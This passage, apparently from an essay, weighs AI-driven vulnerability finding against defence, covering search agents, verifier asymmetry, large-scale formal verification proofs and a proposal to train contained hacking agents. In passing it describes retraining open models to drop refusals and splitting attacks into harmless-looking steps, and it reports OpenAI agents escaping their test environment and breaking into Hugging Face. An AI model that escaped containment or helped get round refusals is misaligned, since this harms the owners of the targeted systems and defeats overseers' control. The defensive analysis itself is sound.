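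The conclusion is too pessimistic, because defenders can start the same search before they release the program. They can then patch everything they find, as OpenAI's agents did in the Linux kernel. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each run of a search agent has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. After 300 runs, each flaw has about a 5% chance of remaining undiscovered, so one remains on average. An attacker who makes 300 runs with the same agent then has about a 61% chance of finding something. If the defender makes 900 runs instead, there is about a 0.2% chance that any flaw remains to be found, however many attackers try.

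This calculation fails if there is a flaw the defender's agent can't find, however many times it runs. An attacker with a different agent may find that flaw quickly. Self-play can leave gaps of this kind even in a very strong system, as it did in KataGo. Defenders would therefore do better to search with several agents trained in different ways than to keep rerunning the best one.

They also need people to deal with the results. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900, or about 8%, of the 23,000 suspected flaws from Anthropic's scan of open-source software, and confirmed 1,726 of them. The other 21,000 or so still needed checking, and somebody then has to patch the real ones and persuade users to install the new versions.

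Defenders who repair code have one advantage over KataGo's developers. A correct length check in the museum's thumbnail program stops every overlong caption, including those nobody has tried, whereas KataGo had to train against each kind of ring separately.

An agent that watches a live network for intruders is more like KataGo, because the protection it provides depends on its own judgement. If it is a commercial product, attackers can buy a copy and train an adversary against it offline until they find behaviour it misses. It would help to keep updating the agent while attackers are still learning to exploit it, which is one of the defences Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go programs.

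### Whether attack is easier to verify

In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Sergej Epp, who works in security, applies Jason Wei's verifier's law to attack and defence. Epp argues that attackers have a more basic advantage because they automatically get clear feedback on whether an attack worked, while most defensive work requires judgement.

Epp gives the example of a company that records a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. If a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about ten correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. An AI system that learned from those alerts would learn mostly from false alarms.

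Epp also compares two AI systems. Google's Sec-Gemini, which reconstructs attacks from records of computer activity, had a precision of about 12%. Microsoft's Project Ire, which checks its claims against the output of analysis tools, reached 98% when it classified Windows drivers. Epp attributes the difference to this checking, but the systems did different jobs, and reconstructing an attack may be harder than classifying a driver.

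Patching looks like an exception to Epp's rule. A verifier can run the original exploit against the patched program to confirm that it fails, then run the program's tests to confirm that everything else still works. However, these checks cover only a few inputs. If Bad(P, x) means that program P does something forbidden when it receives input x, the two sides need to establish different things:

Attacker: ∃x Bad(P, x)

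Defender: ∀x ¬Bad(P, x)

An attacker can prove that an input works with one successful run, but a defender has to show that no input works. Testing can't establish that, because even a one-kilobyte photograph can take 2^8192 different forms. The attacking agent in *P2Patch* often found another way to exploit a flaw after a patch had blocked the first.

Epp is right about this asymmetry, but attackers' goal of staying unnoticed is also hard to verify. Defenders can also build their own verifiers. Epp recommends planting fake passwords that no honest user would touch, replaying recorded attacks to see whether the alarms go off, and writing rules that let a program check a system's settings. Other suggestions are digital signatures that show where software came from, sandboxes that reveal what it does, and maps of the flaws an outsider could reach.

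A commenter named Matthias replied that skilled intruders often use administrators' tools and valid passwords, so they break no rule that a verifier could check. Matthias would also divide networks into sections and replace machines on a schedule, so that an undetected intruder can do less damage.

### Proofs as verifiers

A mathematical proof can establish that no input makes a program misbehave, which testing can't do. In formal verification, somebody states exactly what the program must never do, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program never does it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step. For the museum's thumbnail program, the statement might be that no photograph makes it write outside its reserved memory. This statement is false while the length check is missing, so it can't be proved until somebody adds the check.

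Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Gaps like KataGo's would also do much less harm, because an agent with blind spots would fail to finish some proofs, but any proof that passed the checker would be as reliable as an expert's. Proof-writing also has most of the features that make exploit development easy to practise, including automatic checking, offline search and failures that do little harm.

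In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem showed that formal verification can work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Such work used to be extremely slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system.

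The proofs build on the small test programs, or entry points, that OSS-Fuzz uses to feed inputs into each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that for 239 of these entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

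These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that far more computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 published a proof covering one complete x86 program, which they believe is the first of its kind. Even a perfect proof can't rule out attacks that its model leaves out, such as Spectre if the model ignores the processor's cache.

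A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to state. A museum website proven never to crash can still show visitors one another's private photographs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right statement and model.

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a project to formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves computations ran correctly. The developers announced that scope, but the work established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system, and the system still had a bug. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from the words "formally verified", because people use them to mean many different things.

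During training, an agent that chose which statements to prove could earn its reward by choosing trivial ones, much as a proposer can set problems that teach the solver nothing.

### Teaching defenders' agents to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) argues that defenders have to build hacking agents themselves. (Terry Zhuo also led the CTF-Dojo project.) They first argue that criminals have had to save elaborate attacks for valuable targets because skilled hackers are scarce, and that AI agents make it worthwhile to attack everyone else. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 500 brings in $1,000, then 10,000 attempts cost $10,000 and earn about $20,000.

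Zhuo and colleagues then argue that AI developers' safeguards won't prevent this. Removing exploits from the training data doesn't remove the ability to reason about code. Attackers can retrain a freely downloadable model so that it no longer refuses requests, and can split an attack into steps that each look harmless. Defenders who want to know what is coming therefore need agents that can carry out the attacks first. Zhuo and colleagues propose three measures:

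- **Testing:** build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, including stages that existing tests leave out.
- **Training:** let agents learn by reinforcement learning in simulated networks, where they might discover strategies that people have never documented.
- **Containment:** keep the attacking agents in isolated, monitored networks, and use what they find to train separate agents that can only defend. Developers would release more capable agents in stages.

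The main objection is that training better hacking agents spreads the ability to hack. Much of the evidence for this comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who want to build such agents. They dismiss access controls as a safeguard partly because even restricted models can leak or be copied, and the same could happen to their agents. They also admit that it would be very hard to ensure that only responsible researchers used the agents.

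Isolating agents in a test environment has become less reassuring since July, when OpenAI's agents got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face. A purely defensive agent isn't harmless either, because finding a flaw and explaining its cause is part of an attacker's work.

Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers will develop these abilities anyway. Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without explicit training, which supports their claim but also weakens the case for training specialised hacking agents, because defenders could search their software with the same general models. Specialised agents are worth the added risk only if they find many flaws that general models miss. There is little published evidence on whether they do. GPT-6 Cyber scores only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, and this may be partly because it refuses less often.
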